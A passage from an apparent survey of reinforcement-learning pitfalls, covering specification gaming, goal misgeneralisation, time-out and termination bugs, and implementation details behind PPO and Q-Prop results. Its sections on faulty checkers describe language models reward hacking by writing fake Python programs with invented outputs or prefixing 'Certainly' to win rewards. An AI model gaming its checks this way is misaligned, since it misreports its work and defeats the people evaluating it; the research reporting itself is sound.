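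They removed the bonus during training but kept it when they measured the final policies, so that their scores remained comparable with other people's. The method then learned to walk, and its Humanoid scores were the highest anyone had reported. They mention the standing policies only briefly and give no scores for them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Removing the bonus wasn't enough on its own, because the version that didn't rescale the robot's measurements to a common range never reached a return of 6,000 on Humanoid.

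The bonus may have helped other algorithms. Mania and colleagues suggest that its designers meant to help policies that choose actions partly at random, since these keep the robot moving anyway. The same reward could therefore suit one kind of learner and trap another, so it is hard to blame either the reward or the learner alone.

The bonus also made some published successes hard to interpret. Researchers often reported how many episodes an algorithm needed to reach a chosen return on Humanoid. A Humanoid earns about 5,000 by standing still, but one group had used a threshold of 2,500 and another had used 5,280. Mania and colleagues argued that neither was meaningful evidence of walking, and used 6,000. Even above that threshold, some of their own policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

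### When the reward was right

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right.

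In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

On video, the CoinRun agent's behaviour could pass for specification gaming. Langosco and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation by the agent's score. An agent that games its reward scores well on it, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly. The boat beat human players on the reward it was trained with, but the CoinRun agent earned 0 whenever it missed the coin, instead of the 10 it would have earned by fetching it.

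An agent that has learned to fetch the coin behaves differently from one that has learned to run right only when the two goals conflict. In the training levels, both goals always earned the same reward of 10, so nothing favoured one over the other, and increasing the coin's value wouldn't have helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. The reward and the algorithm stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the lack of variety in the levels was responsible.

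PPO trains a policy alongside a value function. The agent's value function gave high estimates near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the wall at the end was made permeable, the value estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, but the agent kept moving through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right and the value function had learned to favour the wall, while neither had learned to favour the coin.

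Success rates alone could hide the problem by making the agent look merely mediocre at pursuing the right goal. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a character running to the right often bumps into the coin. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

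Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a case that nobody had set up on purpose. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, which an agent gaming its reward would have avoided. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

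The line between specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation depends partly on definitions. Shah and colleagues call a failure specification gaming when the feedback during training is wrong, and goal misgeneralisation when the feedback is right but consistent with several goals. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in "task specification", so by their definition the CoinRun levels were part of a bad specification. The repair under either definition is to vary the levels.

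Sometimes nobody knows how training would have rewarded the odd behaviour. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues at first suspected that its training had consisted mostly of harmless questions and had taught it to be informative whatever the question. But its raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on questions like this were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

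### Checkers that reward the wrong word

Specification gaming now also occurs when language models are trained to solve problems with a program that checks each answer and rewards the ones it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of mistakes by these checkers and concluded that the effect of the mistakes depends less on how frequent they are than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited. If a checker wrongly accepts answers with a feature the model can reproduce, accuracy may stall or collapse.

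The clearest evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately built errors into the checker. Because they also had a correct checker, they could measure the true accuracy of the trained models:

| Checker used in training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
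|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with the "python" checker left both models far worse than before. Qwen wrote what looked like a Python program, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. No program ran, but Qwen followed the code with an output block containing an invented number, and gave that number as its answer.

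A correct answer and a fake program both receive a reward of 1, so a perfect solver would do as well as a cheat. But at the start, Qwen earned the reward on about one honest attempt in five, while the fake program earned it every time. Even the model trained with the correct checker would have earned only about 0.86 per problem by honest work. The fake program therefore gives a higher return than honest work at any skill level the model was likely to reach.

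Accuracy suffered less with "Certainly" because the models could start an answer with the word and then work through the problem as usual, mostly correctly. They stopped improving because the algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same problem. Once all the answers contain "Certainly", they receive the same reward, so the algorithm can't favour the correct ones.

Egashira and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at first and on whether it went with correct answers. To measure the second factor, they took all the answers that contained a given phrase and averaged their advantages under the correct checker. A negative average means that answers with the phrase are worse than the model's other answers to the same problems. They then trained 51 models, each with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of them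 illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. The phrase "Let me verify" had a similar average advantage but was rarer, and the model learned to solve the sums without using it. A checker's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts how much damage it will do.

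Egashira and colleagues tested whether the learning algorithm was at fault, as the final accuracy of 0.6% alone might suggest, by repeating the experiment with two other algorithms. The "python" checker caused a collapse with both, and also with three random seeds and with a model of 32 billion parameters. With the word, task and models fixed, changing the checker was enough to produce or prevent the collapse, so this verdict is much firmer than the one on the boat.

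The collapse depended on the model finding the trick. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned about as well as it did with a correct checker. The collapse also depended on how reliably the trick worked. When the faulty rule applied only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to fall but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the rule. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low average advantage, but that measure uses the correct checker's scores, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty rule applies. A simpler explanation is that the fake program earned about 0.5 per problem, and trying to solve the problems soon earned more.

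These errors were artificial and limited to a single arithmetic task, but Gupta and Joshi report similar results with checkers whose errors were not introduced deliberately. In one study, a language model used as the checker tended to accept answers that merely began as if they were about to reason. By the end of training, 94.26% of the answers consisted of "Thought Process:". Incomplete tests for short programs did little harm. They raised the reward during training by accepting wrong code, but accuracy on separate problems stayed about the same, and the model didn't learn to produce more of the wrongly accepted programs.

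### Goblins in ChatGPT

In a milder case that reached the public, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

OpenAI then ran what amounts to a return comparison on answers that a model had written to the same task during training, comparing the rewards for answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. This was a fault in the reward, because nobody had intended to encourage goblins in particular.

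But the model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy personality, where that reward didn't apply. As mentions rose in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in the others. The reward explains how the habit started, and the model's generalisation explains part of its spread. OpenAI suspects that reused text also contributed, since later training data included model-written answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so how much each mattered is unknown. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to stop it mentioning goblins.

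## Episode endings that distorted learning, 2016–2022

The way a program ends episodes can disrupt training even when the reward is sensible and the algorithm is sound. Most simulated tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, regardless of what has happened. This limit usually speeds up training, because frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience and keep it from staying stuck in a corner for hours.

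Time limits cause trouble for algorithms that bootstrap. These algorithms rightly stop counting future rewards at a termination, such as a fall, but a robot that runs out of time is still standing and would have kept earning rewards. Much of the software of the 2010s used a single signal for both events. The resulting mistakes rarely crashed a program, but some produced weak results that looked like failures of the algorithm or its settings. A related mistake, assigning the wrong value to a real termination, produced good results that people credited to a learned reward.

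### Time-outs treated as terminations

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of task. In a time-limited task, only the rewards before the limit count, as in a game with a fixed playing time. In a time-unlimited task, the limit exists only to help training, and the agent should keep doing well for as long as it runs. Each kind needs its own training target. In the table, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and v is the agent's value estimate:

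| | Target when the task itself ends | Target at the time limit | Target at any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited task | r | r | r + γv(s′, time left) |
| Time-unlimited task | r | r + γv(s′) | r + γv(s′) |
| Common mistake | r | r | r + γv(s′) |

In a time-limited task, running out of time is a real ending, but the agent must be able to predict it, so Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to its observations. In a task with no time limit of its own, they keep bootstrapping when a training episode is cut off, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. The common mistake is to stop bootstrapping at the time limit without telling the agent how much time is left.

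Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step of an endless task, with a discount factor of 0.99, so the true value is 100. The target in the middle of an episode is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which is correct, but the target at a time-out treated as a termination is 1.

The agent sees both targets for the same state, and its estimate settles between them. If it stays in one state for the whole episode and the limit is T steps, one target in T is false, and the estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × (1 − 1/T)):

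| Time limit | Share of false targets | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 2% | 33.6 |
| 200 steps | 0.5% | 66.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 91.0 |
| none | 0 | 100 |

With a limit of 200 steps, one false target in 200 removes a third of the value. This does harm mainly because it reduces distant rewards more than near ones; lowering every option equally would matter little.

Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid with two goals in opposite corners, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move has a reward of -1, staying put has a reward of 0, and episodes stop after three steps. An agent that can see the remaining time goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put, which is the best policy for a three-step game. An agent that bootstraps at time-outs always heads for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy without a time limit. The standard agent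 always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time, so its policy is wrong both with and without the limit.

From a cell that isn't next to a goal, about one move in three runs into the time limit. Suppose a cell is one step from the 20-point goal and five steps from the 50-point goal. Going for the 20 is worth 19, after subtracting 1 for the move. On the longer route, the cell next to the large goal is worth 49, and each cell further back is worth two thirds of the next cell's discounted value, minus 1 for the move. The value falls to 31.3, 19.7, 12.0 and finally 6.9, so the standard agent takes the 20. With bootstrapping at time-outs, the longer route is worth 43.1.

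Hiding the remaining time can also make a task impossible. In another of their examples, an agent can wait, which gives no reward, or jump, which gives a reward of 1, but every step after the jump gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than wait forever, however good its learning algorithm is.

### Hopper, Walker2d and the same mistake in PPO

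Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, in episodes of at most 200 steps, and tested whether it could keep hopping for a million steps. With standard PPO, the longest run across 40 random seeds lasted 7,238 steps. With bootstrapping at time-outs, the robot reached the million-step limit, which is more than two hours of hopping, seven times, though most of the agents trained this way still fell earlier. A later version of the paper raised the training limit to 300 steps and added Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and bootstrapping helped on both robots.

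In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. The agents trained in 50-step episodes and were tested for 1,000 steps. Standard PPO improved at first and then got much worse, which an observer could easily take for instability in PPO. The corrected version reached up to 36 targets in an episode, against 21 for standard PPO. The two versions differed only in how they handled time-outs, so this is good evidence that time-out handling caused the problem.

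In a version of Hopper limited to 300 steps, with no discounting, standard PPO learned to stand in place like the previous section's robots and collect the survival bonus. An agent with the same reward that could also see the remaining time learned to hop forward, and to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little extra distance. The bonus made standing attractive, but PPO stayed in place because it could not see the remaining time.

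Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the time-out correction with a different algorithm, TD3 (a successor to DDPG), and a different physics simulator. Over ten seeds per task, the correction significantly improved results, especially for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which reach the time limit more readily than robots that often fall. Reda and colleagues add that papers often overlook or omit this detail. Two papers could therefore report different scores for the same algorithm because only one bootstrapped at time-outs, and readers would not know why.

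### The large replay buffer

The time-out error also appears to have caused most of a striking result about experience replay. A replay buffer stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Agents such as DQN and DDPG train on random samples from the buffer rather than only on their latest step. This lets them use each transition many times and breaks up runs of similar consecutive steps, which make neural networks hard to train.

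DQN's replay buffer held a million transitions, and many later systems copied that size for very different tasks. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017) argued that the field had badly underestimated the importance of buffer size. Zhang and Sutton suspected that the complexity of deep learning systems was hiding a flaw in experience replay, so they started with a system simple enough for the flaw to be visible.

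Their agent had to find its way through a grid with walls, from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each step had a reward of −1, with no discounting, and episodes stopped after 200 steps. The agent kept its values in a table rather than a network, so an unstable network couldn't be to blame. Zhang and Sutton counted a run as successful once the average return over the last 50 episodes rose above −70. They also tried a remedy called combined experience replay, which adds the latest transition to every training batch. Out of 30 runs per setting, these succeeded:

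| Buffer size | Ordinary replay | With the latest transition added |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 2 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with no buffer also succeeded in all 30 runs, although it needed about 716,000 steps on average, compared with 224,000 for the buffer of 40. Replay could therefore speed up learning about threefold, but the standard buffer size prevented learning completely. Zhang and Sutton blamed outdated data, arguing that the older transitions in a larger buffer bias the agent more.

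Pardo and colleagues suspected that the time limit was causing the failures. They repeated the experiment with the same grid and 200-step limit, using 30 seeds, and again found that large buffers hurt learning. When they bootstrapped at time-outs, buffer size made almost no difference. The large buffer still held just as much old data, so the age of the data alone can't have caused the failures.

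Treating a time-out as a termination is especially misleading in this task because every reward is negative. Suppose time runs out when the agent is 60 steps from the goal. The correct target for its last move is about −61, but treating the time-out as a termination gives −1, the same as for stepping onto the goal, so moving to the place where the episode happened to stop looks as good as reaching the goal.

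The size of the buffer determines how long this mistake lasts. A buffer of 40 discards the false ending after 40 steps, and new experience can then correct the value. A buffer of a million keeps it for at least 5,000 episodes and may replay it at any time. This plausibly explains why size mattered so much, but the replication tests only whether the time-outs were responsible, not exactly how they impaired learning. The paper's text also describes the experiment as undiscounted, while a figure caption gives a discount factor of 0.99.

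The replication leaves several of Zhang and Sutton's other results untouched:

- With a limit of 5,000 steps, the agent with a table of values found the best route at every buffer size, but larger buffers still made it learn more slowly. An agent that moves partly at random nearly always reaches the goal within 5,000 steps, so false endings were probably too rare to explain this.
- A linear value function gave similar results with the same long limit.
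- With neural networks, a buffer of 10,000 did better than both smaller and larger ones on two of the four tasks. Adding the latest transition helped large-buffer agents on all four.

The neural-network results are the most doubtful of these. The grid and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, both had 500-step limits in those experiments. Zhang and Sutton also mention that agents in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, can get stuck doing nothing until time runs out, and a false ending would make waiting look less harmful than it is. Time-outs may have contributed to the results in these tasks, but the gridworld replication can't show whether they did.

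Mishandled time-outs caused most of the harm in the 200-step grid, but the general advice to tune the buffer size still holds. Later papers still cite the original study, by Zhang and Sutton, for that advice. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) summarises it as finding that buffers can be both too small and too large. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) cites it for two statements, that large buffers almost always perform better in conventional reinforcement learning and that small ones can sometimes help. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a study by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues with more than 500,000 trained agents, found that in most tasks it was best never to delete anything from the buffer.

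### Imitation that didn't need an expert

Endings can also distort learning when the program identifies them correctly. A terminated episode has a future value of zero, so ending it is the worst thing an agent can do if all the other rewards are positive, and the best if they are all negative.

Episode endings caused a misattribution in adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a coded reward. A second network, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so it learns to act in ways the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. The best-known version, GAIL, dates from 2016 and commonly uses the reward −log(1 − D). It learned to control simulated walking robots from a handful of demonstrations, which seemed to show that the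 discriminator had learned a good reward.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this with a fixed, untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for every state and action. The agent therefore received −log 0.5, or about 0.69, at every step. It had no information from the expert, yet it reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's. It also outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains a network directly to copy the expert's actions.

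The sign of the reward explains this. D is a probability, so the reward, −log(1 − D), can't be negative. It is about 0.01 when D is 0.01 and 4.6 when D is 0.99. A Hopper that falls loses all later rewards, so it learns to stay up even if the reward is a positive constant. In Hopper's own reward, the survival bonus alone adds up to about 1,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps, so the agent may have learned little more than not to fall.

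The experiment is strong evidence against crediting all of GAIL's success on such tasks to the learned reward. But it leaves about two thirds of the expert's return unexplained, and that part may well require the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that an agent's performance is hard to attribute to the learned reward when an always-positive reward can often solve the task.

### A loop that beats the expert

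An always-positive reward is harmful when the expert aims to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states: s₁, s₂ and a goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal, but the agent goes back from s₂ to s₁ once before taking the same route to the goal.

A fully trained discriminator compares how often each move occurs in the two sets of data. D is the expert's share divided by the sum of the two shares:

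| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of agent's moves | D | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| s₂ to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| s₂ to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The loop returns 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as one the expert never makes and gives it no reward, but the loop still returns more because it collects the reward for the first move twice. If the scores stayed fixed, circling forever would return about 34.8.

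A better policy-learning algorithm would therefore move further from the expert. The expert's path has the higher return only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, far lower than most people use.

Reversing the sign causes the opposite problem. The reward log D is never positive, so each step lowers the total reward and the agent gains by ending the episode early, for example by falling over. A third variant, AIRL, uses log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. But early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so most of the agent's rewards are negative and it may learn to end the episode before it has learned to imitate. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two problems survival bias and termination bias.

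### A learned reward for being finished

Kostrikov and colleagues used the discriminator to score endings as well. Textbooks often treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. Imitation algorithms had also set this reward to zero, often implicitly. But in imitation learning every other reward comes from the discriminator, so there is no reason to fix this one at zero.

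The new method works as follows:

1. It adds a number to the description of every state, which is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others.
2. At the end of each episode, it adds a transition into the absorbing state and another from that state to itself. It does this for the expert's episodes and the agent's.
3. The discriminator trains on these transitions along with the rest, and so learns a reward for having finished.
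4. The value of an ending then includes the discounted sum of that reward from then on.

In the three-state example, suppose the discriminator can't distinguish the expert's absorbing state from the agent's and gives it D = 0.5. The absorbing state then gives a reward of 0.69 per step forever, which has a discounted value of 69.3 on arrival. The expert arrives after two steps and the looping agent after four. With all other rewards unchanged, the discounted total is about 69.7 for the expert's path and 69.0 for the loop. The expert's path now has the higher return because it reaches the absorbing state sooner.

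A formula can give the infinite sum, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that using it made training much less stable than letting the agent learn the value by bootstrapping.

Tests of the method used a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. The arm had to reach a chosen block as quickly as possible in one task and push one block next to another in the second. People supplied 600 demonstrations by controlling the arm in virtual reality. The agent completely failed to imitate these demonstrations when it used the always-positive reward with no special treatment of absorbing states, but it learned quickly when the reward for those states was learned too.

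The human demonstrations were good enough once the program handled endings properly, though someone who saw only the failure might have blamed them because they were noisy and not always efficient. The two results also show why testing on walking robots had hidden the problem: staying in the episode is most of the task for a walker but a waste of time for the arm.

### Testing the bias directly

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into a pair of quick tests. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state and end the episode. Every reward is 1 in one test, so the agent should keep the episode going, and −1 in the other, so it should end the episode. An algorithm that has learned from the expert should pass both tests, while one that merely favours long or short episodes should pass only one.

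Three implementations of GAIL were tested with 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than random when leaving was right. The third did the reverse. A benchmark with only walking tasks would have made the first two look like better imitators.

Orsini and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ended early if the robot fell or dropped a pen, so longer episodes went with better performance. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but adding absorbing states removed that advantage. They varied dozens of other settings at random, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky configuration. They conclude that the reward's bias, rather than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning.

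Once absorbing states had removed the bias, AIRL's reward did best with demonstrations from trained agents, but the always-positive reward, −log(1 − D), did best with human demonstrations. A comparison without absorbing states could also have favored −log(1 − D) for human data, but because of the bias.

### The same bias in a hand-written reward

The problem isn't confined to learned rewards. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum. The standard reward is at most 10 per step, and the episode ends if the pendulum falls. Kobayashi also trained agents with 10 subtracted from every reward, so that no reward was positive, and compared three ways of valuing the state after an ending. The table gives average returns on the original scale over 12 seeds, for one agent based on PPO and one based on SAC,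 another widely used algorithm:

| Value after an ending | PPO-based, positive rewards | PPO-based, negative rewards | SAC-based, positive rewards | SAC-based, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| Agent's own estimate | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberately low estimate | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

When the value after termination was set to the usual zero, subtracting 10 from the reward at each step made both agents perform very badly. A well-balanced pendulum earns about 9,360 over 1,000 steps, which becomes about −640 after the subtraction. A return of 36 corresponds to falling after about four steps, which totals about −4 after the subtraction. The algorithms were not at fault, because both agents learned to fall immediately, which was the better option under the coded reward.

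Kobayashi writes that such offsets shouldn't change the best policy. That is true if every episode has the same length, but not if the agent can avoid the penalty by ending the episode. The fault lay in the combination of reward and ending rule, since either would have been harmless if the other had been different.

Kobayashi's method, in the last row, deliberately underestimates the value after an ending so that the agent never has an incentive to fail. It was tested on a real robot that swung from a bar, where the reward was always negative and an episode ended if a motor drew more than 1 amp. When the value after an ending was set to zero, the robot learned to exceed the current limit as fast as possible, whereas with the low estimate it learned to swing. Kobayashi ran only three trials per method on the robot, but the simulated results were consistent with this.

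### Curiosity and the price of dying

Curiosity experiments face a similar problem. They remove the game's score and reward the agent for encountering things it can't predict. If the program also signals when the agent dies, the agent gets a strong hint about how to play, so doing well at the game doesn't show that curiosity was enough.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained a network to predict features of the next state and used its squared error as the reward, which is therefore never negative. If the reward averages 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, staying alive is worth about 100. Dying leaves only the final reward of 1, so death carries an implicit penalty of about 99.

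Avoiding this penalty can be enough to play well. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks and loses a life by missing it. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score, without any curiosity reward. If the reward for each step were negative, the agent would try to die as quickly as possible.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (2018) removed the end-of-episode signal so that it would not leak information about the game's rules to the agent. The agent kept bootstrapping when it died, so death was just another transition, which took it back to the start of the game. In practice, the agents still avoided dying. They had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there earned little curiosity reward. Their avoidance of death now came from curiosity rather than from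 leaked rules.

Burda and colleagues tested this on 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and compared several ways of extracting the features that the network had to predict. The curious agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with features from a network trained to infer which action the agent had just taken, and in 70% with features from a random, untrained network. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

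These results show that curiosity can produce good scores without the death signal. Burda and colleagues write that earlier experiments without game scores had neglected the issue, but their results don't measure how much the death signal helped in those experiments. Training the same curious agents with and without the signal would measure this directly.

Their change suits their question but would be a mistake in many other tasks. With the ordinary positive rewards, Kobayashi's PPO-based agent scored 1,031 when it bootstrapped past a fall, compared with 5,501 when it did not, because it needed the episode to end there to learn that falling was bad.

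### Separate signals for "terminated" and "truncated"

Correcting the time-out error takes only a small code change, but it requires information about which kind of ending occurred. In Gym, the most widely used software interface for reinforcement learning environments, each step returned an observation, a reward, a flag called "done" and extra information. The flag was true for both terminations and time-outs. An entry in the extra information distinguished the two, but many programmers didn't know it existed.

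The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. Its October 2023 post, *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, attributed the problem to missing documentation and said that tutorials had then spread the mistake. The post reported that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022, from TensorFlow Agents, handled time-outs correctly.

That was nearly five years after Pardo and colleagues published the correction. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* for version 0.25, from 13 July 2022, go further and call most implementations of deep reinforcement learning algorithms incorrect for this reason. Four tutorials are weak evidence for such a broad claim, although Thomas and colleagues' later catalogue of faults also includes incorrect termination and time-out flags.

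Version 0.25 introduced two flags in place of one, and version 0.26 made them the default on 6 September 2022. "Terminated" marks an ending that is part of the task, and "truncated" marks a time-out or any other stop imposed from outside it. Code for a time-unlimited task can then compute the correct target by bootstrapping unless the episode has terminated.

The developers deliberately chose a change that broke existing programs. They had considered a modified "done" flag that carried the extra information, but old code would have kept running and ignored it. They had also considered returning a discount factor instead of a flag, as TensorFlow Agents does, with zero marking a real ending. This too would have made it hard to tell whether a tutorial was up to date, and it would have let the environment determine part of how the agent learns, which Gym had always left to the algorithm.

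Even with the two flags, a researcher has to decide whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, as in a game with a fixed playing time, reaching the limit counts as a termination, and the agent should be able to observe the remaining time. Gym includes an optional component that adds the current time step to the observations. A similar question arises in language-model training when an answer reaches its length limit.

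Programmers can also undo the correction in one line, by setting "done" to true whenever either flag is true. The combined flag correctly shows when to restart the environment, but using it in the training target brings back the old error. Some researchers also kept using the old interface. Kobayashi's 2023 simulations used it and treated time-outs like failures.

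## PPO and TRPO: gains that came from the code, 2017–2026

The handling of time-outs is one of many details that can change a result but often appear only in an algorithm's code. PPO is the best-documented case of an algorithm that got credit for gains that came from such details. John Schulman and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a simpler successor to TRPO, and it did better on many simulated robot tasks. Most people credited PPO's new training objective until *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the gain to other changes in the code.

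### Two early warnings

Software faults were already a known problem when PPO appeared. *OpenAI Baselines: DQN* (OpenAI, 2017), a note released with OpenAI's own DQN code, reported on a sample of ten popular reimplementations of various reinforcement learning algorithms. Six had subtle bugs, which the programs' authors confirmed. Some of the bugs were mild, such as ignoring the gradients on some examples, but the serious ones made a program report higher scores than it had achieved. Ten programs are too few to estimate how common such bugs were in the field.

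OpenAI's implementation of DQN at first played badly at Seaquest, an underwater shooting game. The programmers eventually looked at the images the agent received and saw that the fish were missing. They had set the wrong weight for green when converting the screen to greyscale, though anyone who saw only the scores could have blamed DQN.

Another bug came from an ambiguous sentence in the 2015 DQN paper, which recommends clipping the error term to between −1 and 1. A programmer might clip the error inside the loss, so that an error of 5 counts as 1. Small changes to the network then leave the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from its largest errors. The correct reading is to clip the factor that multiplies the gradient, so that an error of 5 has the same effect as an error of 1. At least one DQN implementation used the wrong version and performed worse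 as a result.

A program can also run well and still differ from the equations in its paper. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, found this in several methods for making policy-gradient updates less noisy. The usual way is to subtract a baseline, a number that depends on the state, from the estimated value of an action. Methods such as Q-Prop used a baseline φ(s, a) that depended on the action as well. Their update is

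(Â − φ(s, a)) ∇ log π(a | s) + ∇E[φ(s, a)],

where Â is the estimated advantage and E is the average over the policy's actions. On average, the second term adds back exactly what the first one takes away, so the baseline should reduce noise without biasing the update.

Tucker and colleagues split the noise into three parts, which come from the states the agent happens to visit, the actions it chooses there, and what follows. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part that comes from the choice of action. On Humanoid and HalfCheetah, learned action-dependent baselines reduced the noise no more than ordinary baselines did. Tucker and colleagues then read the code because the published improvements were still unexplained.

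Q-Prop's code divided the first term by its standard deviation, a common way to stabilise training, but left the second unscaled. Suppose the true gradient is 3, the baseline's share of it is 2 and the standard deviation is 10. The first term is then 3 − 2 and the second is 2. Dividing both by 10 gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is the true gradient on a smaller scale. Dividing only the first gives 0.1 + 2 = 2.1, nearly all of it from the baseline, which is only a learned estimate.

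Q-Prop's published code beat TRPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. When Tucker and colleagues normalised both terms, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO. They used ten seeds and changed only the normalisation, so this is strong evidence that Q-Prop's gain came from the bias its paper said it avoided.

Two other methods had different problems:

- A method based on Stein's identity had reportedly cut the noise by as much as a factor of a million. Its value function was poorly trained, which left a lot of noise that was easy to remove. An ordinary baseline removed about as much.
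- In the robot-control experiments for a method called LAX, the code measured the noise of an estimate that neither of the compared methods used. Another bug gave LAX a different advantage estimator from its competitor. With both errors corrected, LAX did no better than an ordinary baseline.

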